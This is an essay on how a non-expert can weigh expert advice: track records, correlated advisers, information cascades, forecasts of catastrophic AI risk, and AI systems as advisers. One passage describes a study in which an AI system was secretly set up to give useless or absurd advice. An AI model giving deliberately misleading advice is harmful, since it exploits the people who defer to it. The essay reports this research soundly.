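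An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a non-expert to discover. Goldman cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study drugs they expected to do well, which would explain part of the gap. Even so, an unfavourable report that a company paid for should change a reader's mind far more than a favourable one.

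But sponsors can make their influence hard to see. Levy notes that the tobacco industry paid for research that drew attention to real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. Nearly everyone also has some interest that an opponent can point to. Climate scientists, for example, need grants and care about their reputations. Levy doesn't think these interests compromise them as much as oil money compromises their critics, but he doubts that a novice who seriously wondered could establish the difference. Goldman worried more about interests that a whole field shares. If everyone in a field exaggerates its results to attract funding, asking a second member won't reveal it.

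### How much does a track record show?

Goldman thought that an expert's past success might be a novice's best evidence. A novice can sometimes judge whether an expert was right in the past without the knowledge needed to judge whether they are right now, because a statement can change from esoteric (only experts can judge it) to exoteric (anyone can). Today only someone with the right training can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a car owner who can't fix an engine can tell whether it starts after the repair. Once a few experts have proved themselves this way, a novice has some reason to trust the people they trained or recommend.

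A short record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the minister knows that an adviser gets either 80% or 60% of yes-or-no predictions right, but doesn't know which, and the adviser has been right eight times out of ten. An 80% forecaster gets exactly eight right about 30% of the time, and a 60% forecaster about 12% of the time. The likelihood ratio is

(0.8/0.6)⁸ × (0.2/0.4)² ≈ 2.5

so a minister who began undecided should now be only 71% sure of having found the better forecaster. The table shows how the evidence grows if the adviser keeps getting four in five right.

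| Predictions | Correct | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 20 | 16 | 6.2 | 86% |
| 30 | 24 | 16 | 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 97 | 99% |

Few advisers have made fifty clear predictions about anything a minister needs to know. The table's figures also hold only if the minister sees all the predictions. If fifty people each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, the chance that at least one of them gets eight or more right is about 94%. A good record is therefore weaker evidence of skill if it is the reason the minister heard of the adviser. A single adviser can produce the same effect by making many predictions and later mentioning only the successes. The remedy is to write the predictions down beforehand and count them all.

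Some successes are much stronger evidence of expertise than a correct yes-or-no answer. Goldman points out that a doctor choosing among tens of thousands of medicines, or an engineer planning a Moon landing, is very unlikely to succeed by luck. Suppose a mechanic correctly names the one faulty part out of fifty at the first attempt. A guesser would do that 2% of the time and a good mechanic perhaps 80% of the time, so the success is 40 times as likely from a good mechanic as from a guesser. Eight correct yes-or-no predictions out of ten are only about 7 times as likely from a forecaster who is right 80% of the time as from someone tossing a coin.

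The minister may also be unable to tell which predictions came true. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces your brake pads. If the new pads work, you know that the mechanic can fit them, but not that you needed them. To find that out, you would have to assign many drivers to mechanics at random and compare the results. Predictions about public policy are even harder to check. One study attributed more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in the OECD countries to the recession that began in 2008, but there is also evidence that overall death rates tend to fall during recessions. Researchers haven't resolved the conflict, so nobody can say confidently whether an adviser who predicted in 2008 that the recession would lead to more deaths was right, even though deaths are easier to count than most things governments care about. In the minister's own case, if the tests lead the company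 to withhold the model, nobody will learn what would have happened if it had gone on sale.

Track records can be a poor guide to whom to trust, even when everyone can see them and they are scored perfectly. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once a round and predicts the result, and everyone can see how accurate the others' predictions have been. When the scientists learned only from their own tosses, those with the highest standing increasingly had the most accurate beliefs. But when they also moved their beliefs towards those of the best performers, the community became less accurate on average, and a scientist's standing became a much poorer guide to their accuracy. Some scientists did well in the early rounds by luck, and the rest copied them. Everyone's opinions then became so similar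 that it was hardly possible to tell good scientists from bad ones by their records.

Accuracy improved greatly when the simulated scientists waited for fifty tosses before listening to anyone. Huang notes that a similar model by Bruner and Holman, in which people learn slowly whom to consult, gave much more encouraging results. Her simulation is therefore mainly a warning against acting on short records. A minister who chooses the most respected specialist in a new field may be relying on someone who was lucky early on and whom the rest of the field then followed.

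### Can outsiders use these tests at all?

Levy accepts that Goldman listed the right things to check, and thinks that people already check them. But he denies that checking them can help someone truly at a loss about whom to trust. People who trust the main universities and newspapers rely on them to learn who has good credentials, whose funding is suspicious and whose predictions came true, while people who distrust them rely on other sources. Both groups make these checks, but they reach opposite conclusions because they started by trusting different sources. On this view, the checks only extend trust that a person already has. Levy advises people to "trust well", which he admits may not be very useful advice.

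Levy supports this with an argument about epistemic trespassers, experts who pass judgement on questions in someone else's field. Philosophers generally consider such judgements unreliable. If a good physicist can't be relied on to settle a dispute among epidemiologists, Levy sees no reason to expect better from a novice trying to judge whether the epidemiologists are too dependent on one another or whether their funding has corrupted them. He adds that the tests will tend to fail in the disputes where people most want them, because a dispute that anyone could settle by looking at the record would already have been settled.

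C. Thi Nguyen, another philosopher, reached a similar conclusion about particular fields in 2020. Outsiders can test expertise in some fields, since anyone can see whether a bridge stays up. Nguyen argued that they have no such test in others, such as ethics and art criticism, where only someone with good judgement in the field can recognise it in other people. He called these fields cognitive islands. People who start with poor moral judgement will tend to choose poor moral advisers, learn from them, and become even worse at choosing. The minister's question about whether a model can break into computers can be tested by letting the model try, but the question of whether AI will be catastrophic for humanity in the long run is much closer to a cognitive island.

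Grundmann is more hopeful. He thinks laypeople can recognise working scientists, and have good reason to think them competent because science selects them through training, open competition and criticism. A layperson should therefore accept whatever most of the relevant scientists agree on, unless there are signs that the field has stopped working properly, as Soviet biology did under Trofim Lysenko. Levy could rightly reply that this only helps people who already trust science, and some people don't. That is less of a problem for ministers, who usually trust it. A more serious problem is that the method doesn't work when the scientists are divided.

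Other replies to the pessimists rely on how people behave. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) compares Goldman's tests with evidence that the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier collected on how people judge messages. People tend to give more weight to sources that have been right before, that have access to the relevant information and whose incentives match their own, but they depart from this ideal systematically, often along social or cultural lines. The paper also discusses the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argued in 2011 that anyone with internet access and basic research skills could work out whom to believe about climate change, partly by noticing that those who deny human influence avoid peer review. Levy does not dispute the evidence that people apply the tests, but he doubts that applying them picks out the right side in a dispute that has lasted for years.

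Levy's case is most convincing for a citizen choosing sides in a famous controversy, where one side may have spent decades learning to imitate the signs of expertise. A minister often faces a less public disagreement, where several weak signs can add up. If three independent signs each favour one adviser by 2 to 1, together they favour that adviser by 8 to 1. A minister can also create evidence by having both advisers write down what they expect the model to do before anyone tests it. The department can keep the results for the next time they disagree. Levy himself thinks effort should go into institutions that make the signs of trustworthiness more reliable, and he compares them to the trade associations and stock exchanges that allowed strangers to do business with one another.

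### The dispute over catastrophic AI risk

Leading AI researchers disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and their disagreement is a hard case for all five tests. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. LeCun has dismissed such fears as ridiculous. A non-expert can't choose between them by credentials, since they won the same prize for the same line of work, or by expert agreement, since the field has no consensus on the question. All three have answered the other side's arguments in public many times, and a listener who can't judge the answers will notice only that both sides keep giving them.

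Their interests provide a little more evidence. LeCun worked for Meta, which develops AI, for much of the dispute, while Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. But people can also gain attention and funding by warning about AI. Both sides have made bad predictions, though two well-known mistakes are very weak evidence about who is right about extinction. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years, but radiologists still have plenty of work. LeCun said in a 2022 interview that language models trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but models were soon answering that question correctly.

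The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, collected evidence more systematically. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were superforecasters and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed its four stages to encourage accurate forecasts and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and everyone could debate and forecast again.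 If the two sides had disagreed only because they hadn't heard each other's arguments, their forecasts should then have moved closer together.

It made little difference. The median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. A later exercise brought together people who were even further apart. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best they found could be expected to narrow the gap of about twenty percentage points by only one point.

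Waiting wouldn't settle the matter either. If humanity is still here in 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% over the specialists' 3% by just 1.03 to 1, since both groups thought survival very likely. Evidence of which group forecasts better therefore has to come from other questions. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored both groups' forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found them about equally accurate overall.

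Both specialists and superforecasters expected too little progress in AI, and the superforecasters were further off. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute reported that language models did much better than participants had expected on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). According to the Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred, and specialists had given 24.6%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH between 2021 and 2023.

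The two averages favour the specialists by roughly 2.5 to 1, the same as eight correct predictions out of ten in the earlier example. Counting each benchmark as a separate success and multiplying the ratios would be a mistake, because the forecasters who missed one probably missed the others for the same reason, that language models improved faster than they expected. A minister who trusted both groups equally would put the risk of extinction at about 1.7%, and one who trusted the specialists 2.5 times as much would put it at about 2.3%. Even that small increase is justified only if people who foresaw faster progress also know more about where it leads, and someone could expect very capable AI and still think it will be safe.

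There are also reasons to doubt that any of these small percentages mean much. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, notes that its respondents were experts on AI, not forecasting, and that their answers depended on how the questions were asked. It cites an extreme case from a related study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Those who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave much lower estimates. Specialists' estimates may vary less, but a minister who is given a figure such as 3% should still ask what question the respondents were answering.

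A minister may not have to choose between the two camps. Risk estimates of 0.38% and 3% both justify a precaution that is worth taking whenever the risk is above 0.1%, and neither justifies one that is worth taking only above 10%. The dispute matters for decisions whose threshold lies between the two estimates, so it makes sense to check where the threshold lies before spending months deciding whom to believe.

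### When the adviser is an AI system

Officials can now put technical questions to AI systems, but some of Goldman's tests work better than others on these systems. Performance in argument is almost worthless as a test, because a language model can argue well for either side. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write advice about everyday dilemmas. In one, a person has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online. The model wrote equally fluent cases for keeping the promise and for breaking it.

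An AI adviser should be easiest to judge by its track record. A department could spend an afternoon asking a system a thousand questions with known answers, which no human expert would sit through, and could do the same with rival systems. The result applies only to that version of the system and that kind of question, and it is worthless if the answers were in the system's training data. Lange would defer to a system only if it had been accurate for a sustained period in a particular domain, if someone kept checking it, and if users had a way to notice when something had gone wrong. In 2025 he thought that few systems would easily qualify, and that the closest were narrow ones, such as those that read medical images after rigorous clinical validation. General-purpose models have become far more capable since then, but greater capability alone doesn't meet his conditions. A model that is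 excellent at mathematics may have no track record of judging whether a new AI system is dangerous.

People may not use a record even when they have one. In their first experiment, Landes and colleagues showed 189 people in the UK advice written by GPT-4o, and told some of them that it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but the advice influenced them about equally under either label.

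The second experiment, with 490 people, tested track records more directly. Participants put their own questions to a system called AdviceAI, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be either helpful or useless. One person who asked the useless version about lazy teammates was told that the group should hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three kinds of potted plant. All participants then received competent advice on a dilemma they had already judged. Those who had used the useless version trusted the system less and said they were less willing to follow its advice. But the system's earlier performance made no significant difference to how far the advice moved participants' answers, which shifted by an average of 18.5 points on a 100-point scale.

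A third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for the advice. Advice to take the selfish option was no more persuasive with good reasons than when the system merely restated the dilemma. Absurd reasons, such as a prediction by fortune-telling squirrels, moved people about seven points away from the selfish option. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check only whether advice seems good enough, and defer to it if it does.

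These were small personal dilemmas with no agreed right answer, and the participants had nothing to lose by being wrong. A minister whose department can check the advice might do better. Still, the second experiment suggests a danger that Goldman's problem leaves out. The participants could tell the good adviser from the bad one, the step that worries Levy, but both advisers influenced them about equally. A minister who wants a track record to count should decide how much weight an adviser deserves before hearing the advice.

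## How much does agreement among advisers prove?

A minister who can't decide which adviser to trust could consult several and see whether they agree. Suppose three advisers, each right four times in five, examine the AI model separately and all say that it has the dangerous capability. If their mistakes are unrelated, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 4. The odds go from 30 to 70 to 1,920 to 70, and the minister's probability rises from 30% to 96%. But if the second and third advisers never looked at the model and only repeated what the first had told them, the minister has heard one opinion three times and should stay at 63%, the probability after a single "yes".

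Both meetings would sound the same, but a minister whose threshold for requiring tests is 67% should require them only after the first.

Counting advisers can even move a minister's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose five advisers say yes and two say no, but four of the five are repeating the fifth, while the two who say no investigated separately. The minister has heard only one independent yes and two independent noes, which should lower the probability from 30% to just under 10%.

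### Advisers who make the same mistakes

Most advisers are neither copies of one another nor fully independent. They may have read the same papers or learned the same methods, so they tend to go wrong together. Statisticians measure this with the correlation of their errors, r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the advisers always make the same error. When advisers give numerical estimates, such as how many months it will take a company to build its next model, the average of n estimates is as accurate as the average from this many independent advisers:

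n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the effective number of sources. The formula assumes that the advisers are equally good, that none is biased in a known direction, and that every pair has the same correlation. It comes from the way errors cancel when estimates are averaged. If the errors are unrelated, some advisers guess too high and others too low, and averaging n estimates divides the variance (the average squared error) by n. Errors that all the advisers share don't cancel, however many advisers the minister adds.

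| Advisers | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1.1 |

If advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten advisers is less accurate than the average of two whose errors are unrelated, and the average of a hundred is still slightly less accurate. If a single adviser is typically out by 12 months, the average of ten independent advisers will be out by about 4 months, but the average of ten with a correlation of 0.5 will be out by about 9.

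The formula is only a rough guide for yes-or-no verdicts, because with those it also matters how the correlation arises. Suppose that half the time ten advisers all repeat one source, which is right 80% of the time, and half the time they investigate separately, each with the same accuracy. The correlation of their errors is again 0.5. If all ten say yes, the minister should be only 66% sure of the capability, hardly more than after hearing one adviser. Ten separate investigators would all be right only about 11% of the time, so unanimity suggests that they were copying. If eight said yes and two said no, the minister would know that they had investigated separately, and could be more than 99% sure. In real groups, copying and separate investigation are harder to tell apart, but a few dissenters can still make a majority more believable.

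### Does a follower's agreement count?

Goldman listed agreement among experts as one of his five tests, but he also explained when it proves nothing. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and compared them to people passing on a rumour. Hearing the rumour from a fourth person doesn't make it more likely to be true if all four heard it from the same source.

He proved the point with likelihood ratios. When an adviser and a follower both endorse a claim, the likelihood ratio for the pair is the adviser's own ratio multiplied by

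P(follower agrees | adviser endorses it, claim true) / P(follower agrees | adviser endorses it, claim false)

A blind follower is certain to agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so this fraction is 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who goes along with the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, if they are just as likely to do so when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right.

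A follower who catches some of the leader's mistakes does add some evidence. Suppose an official endorses 95% of the adviser's true claims and 70% of the false ones. The official's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 95/70, or about 1.4, and raises the minister's confidence in a claim from 63% to 70%. Agreement from a second independent adviser would have raised it to 87%. The official's disagreement would be much more informative. The official rejects only 5% of true claims but 30% of false ones, so an objection divides the odds by six and lowers the minister's confidence from 63% to 22%. A minister with loyal staff should therefore listen most carefully on the rare occasions when they object.

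Goldman described two ways a second expert can add evidence. The expert might reach the same conclusion by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or might hear the first expert's reasons and look for problems the first hadn't considered. He thought a novice could often expect scientists to criticise one another in this way. But he also thought people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other, so a novice shouldn't assume they are independent.

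The philosopher David Coady replied in 2006 that a follower can add evidence without examining the claim. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt recount his example of a weather forecaster. People who know the forecaster's record may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging who can predict it. If they believe the forecast because this forecaster made it, their belief gives a stranger more reason to believe it too.

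A numerical example shows that Coady was right about such cases. Suppose that, as far as the minister knows, there is a two-thirds chance that the adviser is a real expert, who is right 95% of the time, and a one-third chance that the adviser is a bluffer, who is right half the time. On average, the adviser is still right 80% of the time, so a "yes" raises the minister's confidence to 63%, as before. A colleague of the minister's knows nothing about AI but is good at spotting bluffers, and relies on 90% of experts and only 30% of bluffers. If the colleague accepts the adviser's "yes" without looking at the AI model, the minister's confidence should rise to 77%. That is a bigger increase than the one from 63% to 70%.

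This case satisfies Goldman's own condition for adding evidence, although Coady thought that cases like it refuted Goldman's principle. Bluffers make more of the false claims, so a colleague who avoids bluffers will accept about 78% of the true "yes" answers the minister hears but only 40% of the false ones. Goldman's mathematics is still correct, but his picture of the blind follower is misleading, because someone who seems to follow blindly may have chosen carefully whom to follow.

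Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013 and argued that even a completely dependent opinion adds support if the person holding it used their own judgement in relying on the source. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett separates the follower's trust in the source from the follower's agreement on a particular question. He imagines a student called Chad who checks that Beth is good at logic and then copies her exam answer. Chad's favourable opinion of Beth is a reason to trust her answer. But if we already know his opinion of her, we learn nothing more from seeing him copy her answer, and we would have had just as much reason to trust Beth if Chad had missed the exam. Similarly, once the minister knows that the colleague trusts the adviser, the minister shouldn't count the colleague's agreement as new evidence each time the adviser says something.

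Barnett's general test is whether we could have predicted the agreement. If we could be certain beforehand that two people would reach the same conclusion, their opinions together are worth only as much as one of them. This also applies to people who have never met. Barnett imagines that millions of people judge a chicken's sex by how it struts, while one person, Dawn, judges it by how it moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions say the chicken is male and Dawn says it is female, it is equally likely to be either. In the same way, if ten laboratories run the same safety test on an AI model, their agreement is good evidence that nobody ran the test badly, but it can't show that the test would detect the capability it is meant to find.

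### How rational people can all follow a mistake

Coady accepted that there was some truth in Goldman's principle, and used economists' work on information cascades to illustrate it. In an information cascade, people rationally copy earlier choices and so stop revealing what they know themselves. Abhijit Banerjee described the process in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch in a separate paper that year.

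Suppose officials at a meeting take turns saying whether the AI model has the capability. Each starts out thinking the chances are even and has one private piece of evidence, which is right 70% of the time. They hear the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. Each gives the verdict that seems more likely to be right, or tosses a coin if the two seem equally likely.

The first official can only go by their own evidence. Suppose they say yes. If the second official's evidence also points to yes, the second official says yes too. If it points to no, it exactly cancels what they learned from the first official, so they toss a coin. Suppose the second official says yes, whether because of their evidence or the coin toss.

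The third official now knows that the first had evidence for yes and that the second probably did too. Even if the third official's own evidence points to no, there is still a 57% chance that the model has the capability, so they say yes. The fourth official can work out that the third would have said yes whatever their evidence was. The fourth therefore learns nothing from the third verdict, and also says yes regardless of their own evidence. Everyone after that does the same, so the verdicts from the third onward add no evidence.

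If the first two officials disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third is in the position the first was in. We can therefore calculate how often the cascade ends up right:

- The first two both give the right answer with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 59.5%. (The second is right 70% of the time from their own evidence, and half of the other 30% by coin toss.)
- They both give the wrong answer with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 19.5%.
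- They disagree the other 21% of the time, and the process starts again.

The eventual cascade is right with probability 59.5/(59.5 + 19.5), or about 75%, however many officials attend. That is only slightly better than asking one official, who would be right 70% of the time. If eleven officials had instead written down what their own evidence suggested before the meeting, the majority would have been right 92% of the time.

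Everyone at the meeting acted reasonably. The third official was more likely to be right by agreeing with the others, but doing so withheld a piece of evidence from everyone who spoke later. A long run of agreement can therefore be easy to overturn. After a hundred officials have said yes, the chance that they are right is still 75%. If an independent adviser who is right four times in five then says no, that chance should fall to 43%. A minister who counted the adviser as one voice against a hundred would be far too confident that the officials were right.

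Real officials can say more than yes or no. If the third official had said, "I'm going with yes, but my own evidence points to no," the fourth could have learned from it. This is the practical reason to report an independent impression separately from an all-things-considered view. Officials can also submit their views in writing before anyone speaks, which works even if a junior official is unwilling to contradict two senior colleagues.

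### Where do forecasts about AI come from?

People who work on AI risk often ask one another about their "AI timelines", meaning when they expect AI to reach a very advanced level. A forum post from October 2022, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, warned that they might be treating each other's answers as independent when everything they knew came from the same few people (ten, in the post's illustration). The concern was that people who kept hearing the same forecast would become too confident in it.

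In 2018, one reader of the post tried to trace such a forecast after hearing from more than a dozen people that AI would very soon reach a certain milestone. When asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted thought so. The reader spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who had also heard it from others, and traced the forecast to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. AI reached the milestone about a year later. Hassabis was in a good position to know, so believing the forecast may have been quite reasonable, but it would have been a mistake to believe it more firmly because a dozen people repeated it.

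The post also advertised a survey of whom people deferred to most, second-most and third-most on timelines. According to *Deference on AI timelines* (2023), 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI risk, answered it that month. The two most common answers, each given at least twice as often as any of the rest, were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy who had written a long report forecasting AI timelines. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, all well known for writing about AI risk, and then many others with fewer mentions each. The pattern was much the same when the organisers gave more weight to people's first choices.

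The organisers also grouped the answers, because they thought some of these people's views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Cotra, her report, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster, and Yudkowsky and the research institute he founded in another. Someone who consulted Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano would have heard three opinions that may not be independent. The survey doesn't measure how far the three would make the same errors, so we can't use it to calculate an effective number of sources.

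The survey is also weak evidence of how common deference is. Anyone who saw the post could answer, and the organisers warned that respondents probably weren't typical even of the forums' users. People with their own views may have been keener to take part. A commenter on the results suspected that some respondents chose "myself" because it sounds impressive, and that some of the people named less often were themselves deferring to those named more often. Either would make the survey understate how much people deferred. The organisers also noted that respondents had to decide for themselves how much thought makes a borrowed view independent.

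### When a whole field follows one thinker

In *The problem of graceful deference*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen regrets giving a strategic argument for decision theory. He also blames deference for a much larger mistake. He considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the risk of human extinction from AI, and thinks that many people who wanted to reduce the risk took their strategy from Yudkowsky. As a result, he believes, they put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerously capable AI. He calls this a correlated failure because people who might have noticed the mistake on their own made it by deferring to the same person.

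Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, found this account strange. He thought Yudkowsky had made several strategic mistakes that were obvious at the time, and said he had argued against them then. For example, Yudkowsky had believed that a small team could take the time to make advanced AI safe and still win the race to build it, and had worried too little that his plan would inspire others to join the race. Dai also held Yudkowsky partly responsible for the deference, because Yudkowsky wrote so confidently and did not push back when people relied on him too much. Dai argued that anyone planning to spend a career on AI risk could have studied these questions first.

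Benson-Tilsen replied that the questions were very hard, that any one of them could take a career, and that he couldn't have become an expert on them when he was just starting out. He also said that Dai had misread him as defending deference to Yudkowsky, when his point was that deferring had gone badly even though people had picked the best person to defer to. Between about 2016 and 2019, he said, he had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer. Dai accepted that he had partly misunderstood, but still thought it was a poor example, because many of these people could have deferred less. He suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to strategic questions, and that people had wrongly assumed he was equally good at choosing a strategy.

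They disagree about Yudkowsky's ability, but the danger Benson-Tilsen describes doesn't depend on who is right. Suppose Yudkowsky was right 80% of the time on strategic questions and a newcomer was right 60% of the time. Each newcomer would do better by following him, but if they all did, the whole field would be wrong on one question in five, and nobody would be looking for the mistake. A field can reduce this risk by having some people work on approaches the leading thinker doubts, and Benson-Tilsen wishes people had been more open to them. Whether this field neglected persuasion is harder to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened if it had divided its efforts differently.

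### Does it help to say whom one defers to?

In *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), Benson-Tilsen recommends that people remedy such failures by being open about deferring. They should name the person an idea came from, separate what they have seen for themselves from what they have heard, and give their independent impression as well as their final probability. Someone who can't defend a borrowed view can send a critic to the person who holds it, and can say what would make them stop trusting that person.

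With these habits, three officials who say yes would each add "because the adviser told me", and the minister would stop at 63% instead of going to 96%. Naming sources also makes errors easier to trace. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a claim that a drug causes brain bleeds. A listener who knows the subject can't do much with the bare claim, but if the speaker names the study it came from, the listener may know that the study's analysis was wrong.

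The hardest part may be noticing that you are deferring. A commenter on the 2022 post pointed out that when someone we respect says AI is a certain number of years away for technical reasons, we may think the reasons changed our mind when we mostly used them as an excuse to trust the person. The speaker may also have left out, or not known, the arguments on the other side. A listener who found the reasons convincing will honestly report their view as independent, even if the fact that they were convinced is only weak evidence for the claim.

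People also have motives to hide that an opinion is borrowed. Admitting it can make an official look unprepared, and someone who expects to have to defend every opinion in debate may pretend to have worked it out. Benson-Tilsen therefore asks listeners to treat "I'm deferring to Carol" as a respectable answer. One reader of *The problem of graceful deference* worried that people would stop offering arguments that others could test, and suggested naming the real source of a belief and then giving the best argument for it. Benson-Tilsen agreed.

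Disclosure takes little effort and is worth asking for, but it can't replace independent advice. If it shows that three opinions are one, the minister still needs to find a second. It also has to trace each view to its source, because two officials may name different advisers who both got their view from the same third person. Advisers who make the same mistake because they used the same test or data may have nobody to name, so the minister should ask what they looked at as well as who told them.

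### When every leader asks the same AI

AI systems let thousands of leaders consult the same adviser on the same day. Suppose ten governments face the same technical question, and each has its own human adviser who is right 80% of the time. If the advisers' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that more than half of the governments get the wrong answer is about 0.6%. If they all switch to one AI system that is right 90% of the time and gives them all the same answer, each government halves its risk of error, so each has a good reason to switch. But the chance that more than half of them are wrong rises to 10%, and because they are all wrong at the same time, none of them can warn the others.

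Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, in *First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation* (2026), mathematically modeled a similar problem within a single panel. Each member forms their own view, then sees an AI system's answer and either copies it or keeps their own. In one example, 50 people choose among three answers, and they are on average at least 30 percentage points more likely to choose the right answer than either wrong one. If nobody copies the AI, the formula guarantees that the right answer will win at least 79% of the time. If each person has a 10% chance of copying an AI that is right only 20% of the time, that guaranteed minimum drops to 16%.

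These are worst-case guarantees, so the panel's actual accuracy could be much higher. The guarantee falls to 68% even when the AI is always right, although copying a perfect adviser can't make a panel less accurate. Karge and colleagues attribute this drop to the voting theorem they used, which in effect allows the AI to support all the wrong answers as well as the right one. Their model gives a reason to worry about people copying a poor AI system, but it can't show how much this harms real panels.

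A minister may not know that the advisers share a source. Three specialists could each ask the same AI system and then give its answer in their own words, with their own reasons. The minister can ask what each of them thought before consulting it. For an important question, the department could have them write down their views before they see the AI's answer, as the panel members do in Karge and colleagues' model.

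Consulting a second AI system helps only if it makes different mistakes, and two companies may have trained their systems on much of the same text. A department that tests the systems' track records can also measure how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose it gives two systems the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each gets 100 wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 10 of the same questions. If both are wrong on 60, the correlation of their errors is about 0.56, and their agreement on a new question of the same kind has a likelihood ratio of about 14. The ratio would be 9 for one system's answer alone and 81 for agreement between two systems with unrelated errors.

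## What if the adviser has a stake in the decision?

The advisers discussed so far have made only honest mistakes. One of Goldman's five tests for novices is to check an expert's interests, but a minister who finds one still has to decide what to do about it. The company that built an AI model usually knows more about it than anyone else, and also stands to gain or lose money from the minister's decision. A minister who ignored everyone with a stake would have few well-informed people left to ask.

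Economists study this problem with models of cheap talk, which is advice that takes no money or effort to give and that the listener can't check. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) sets out the standard model. An adviser who knows more than the leader sends a message, and the leader then makes a decision that affects them both. Each knows how the other's aims differ from their own. The leader would correct for a predictable lie, so the adviser is vague instead and reveals only which of several intervals contains the true answer.

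### A worked case

Suppose the right level of regulation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (none) to 1 (the strictest possible). Only the adviser knows the right level. The minister wants to choose that level, but the adviser always wants one 0.1 higher. Each one's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the chosen level and the level they prefer.

The adviser can't credibly report an exact number. If the minister believed every report, the adviser would add 0.1 to the true number. A minister who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the adviser would add 0.2 instead, and soon the minister could learn nothing from the reports.

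A rougher report does better. Suppose the adviser says only whether the right level is below or above 0.5, and the minister picks the middle of that range, 0.25 or 0.75. If the right level is 0.45, the adviser wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so the adviser says "above". The adviser will say "above" whenever the right level is over 0.4. A minister who works this out will choose 0.2 or 0.7 instead, which moves the adviser's switching point down to 0.35. The adjustments continue until the switching point settles at 0.3.

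With the cutoff at 0.3, the adviser has no reason to lie. The minister chooses 0.15 after hearing "below 0.3" and 0.65 after hearing "above 0.3". If the right level is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. If the right level is higher, the adviser prefers to say "above", and if it is lower, "below". The adviser could credibly divide the range into three only if the bias were under about 0.083, and could say nothing credible if it were 0.25 or more.

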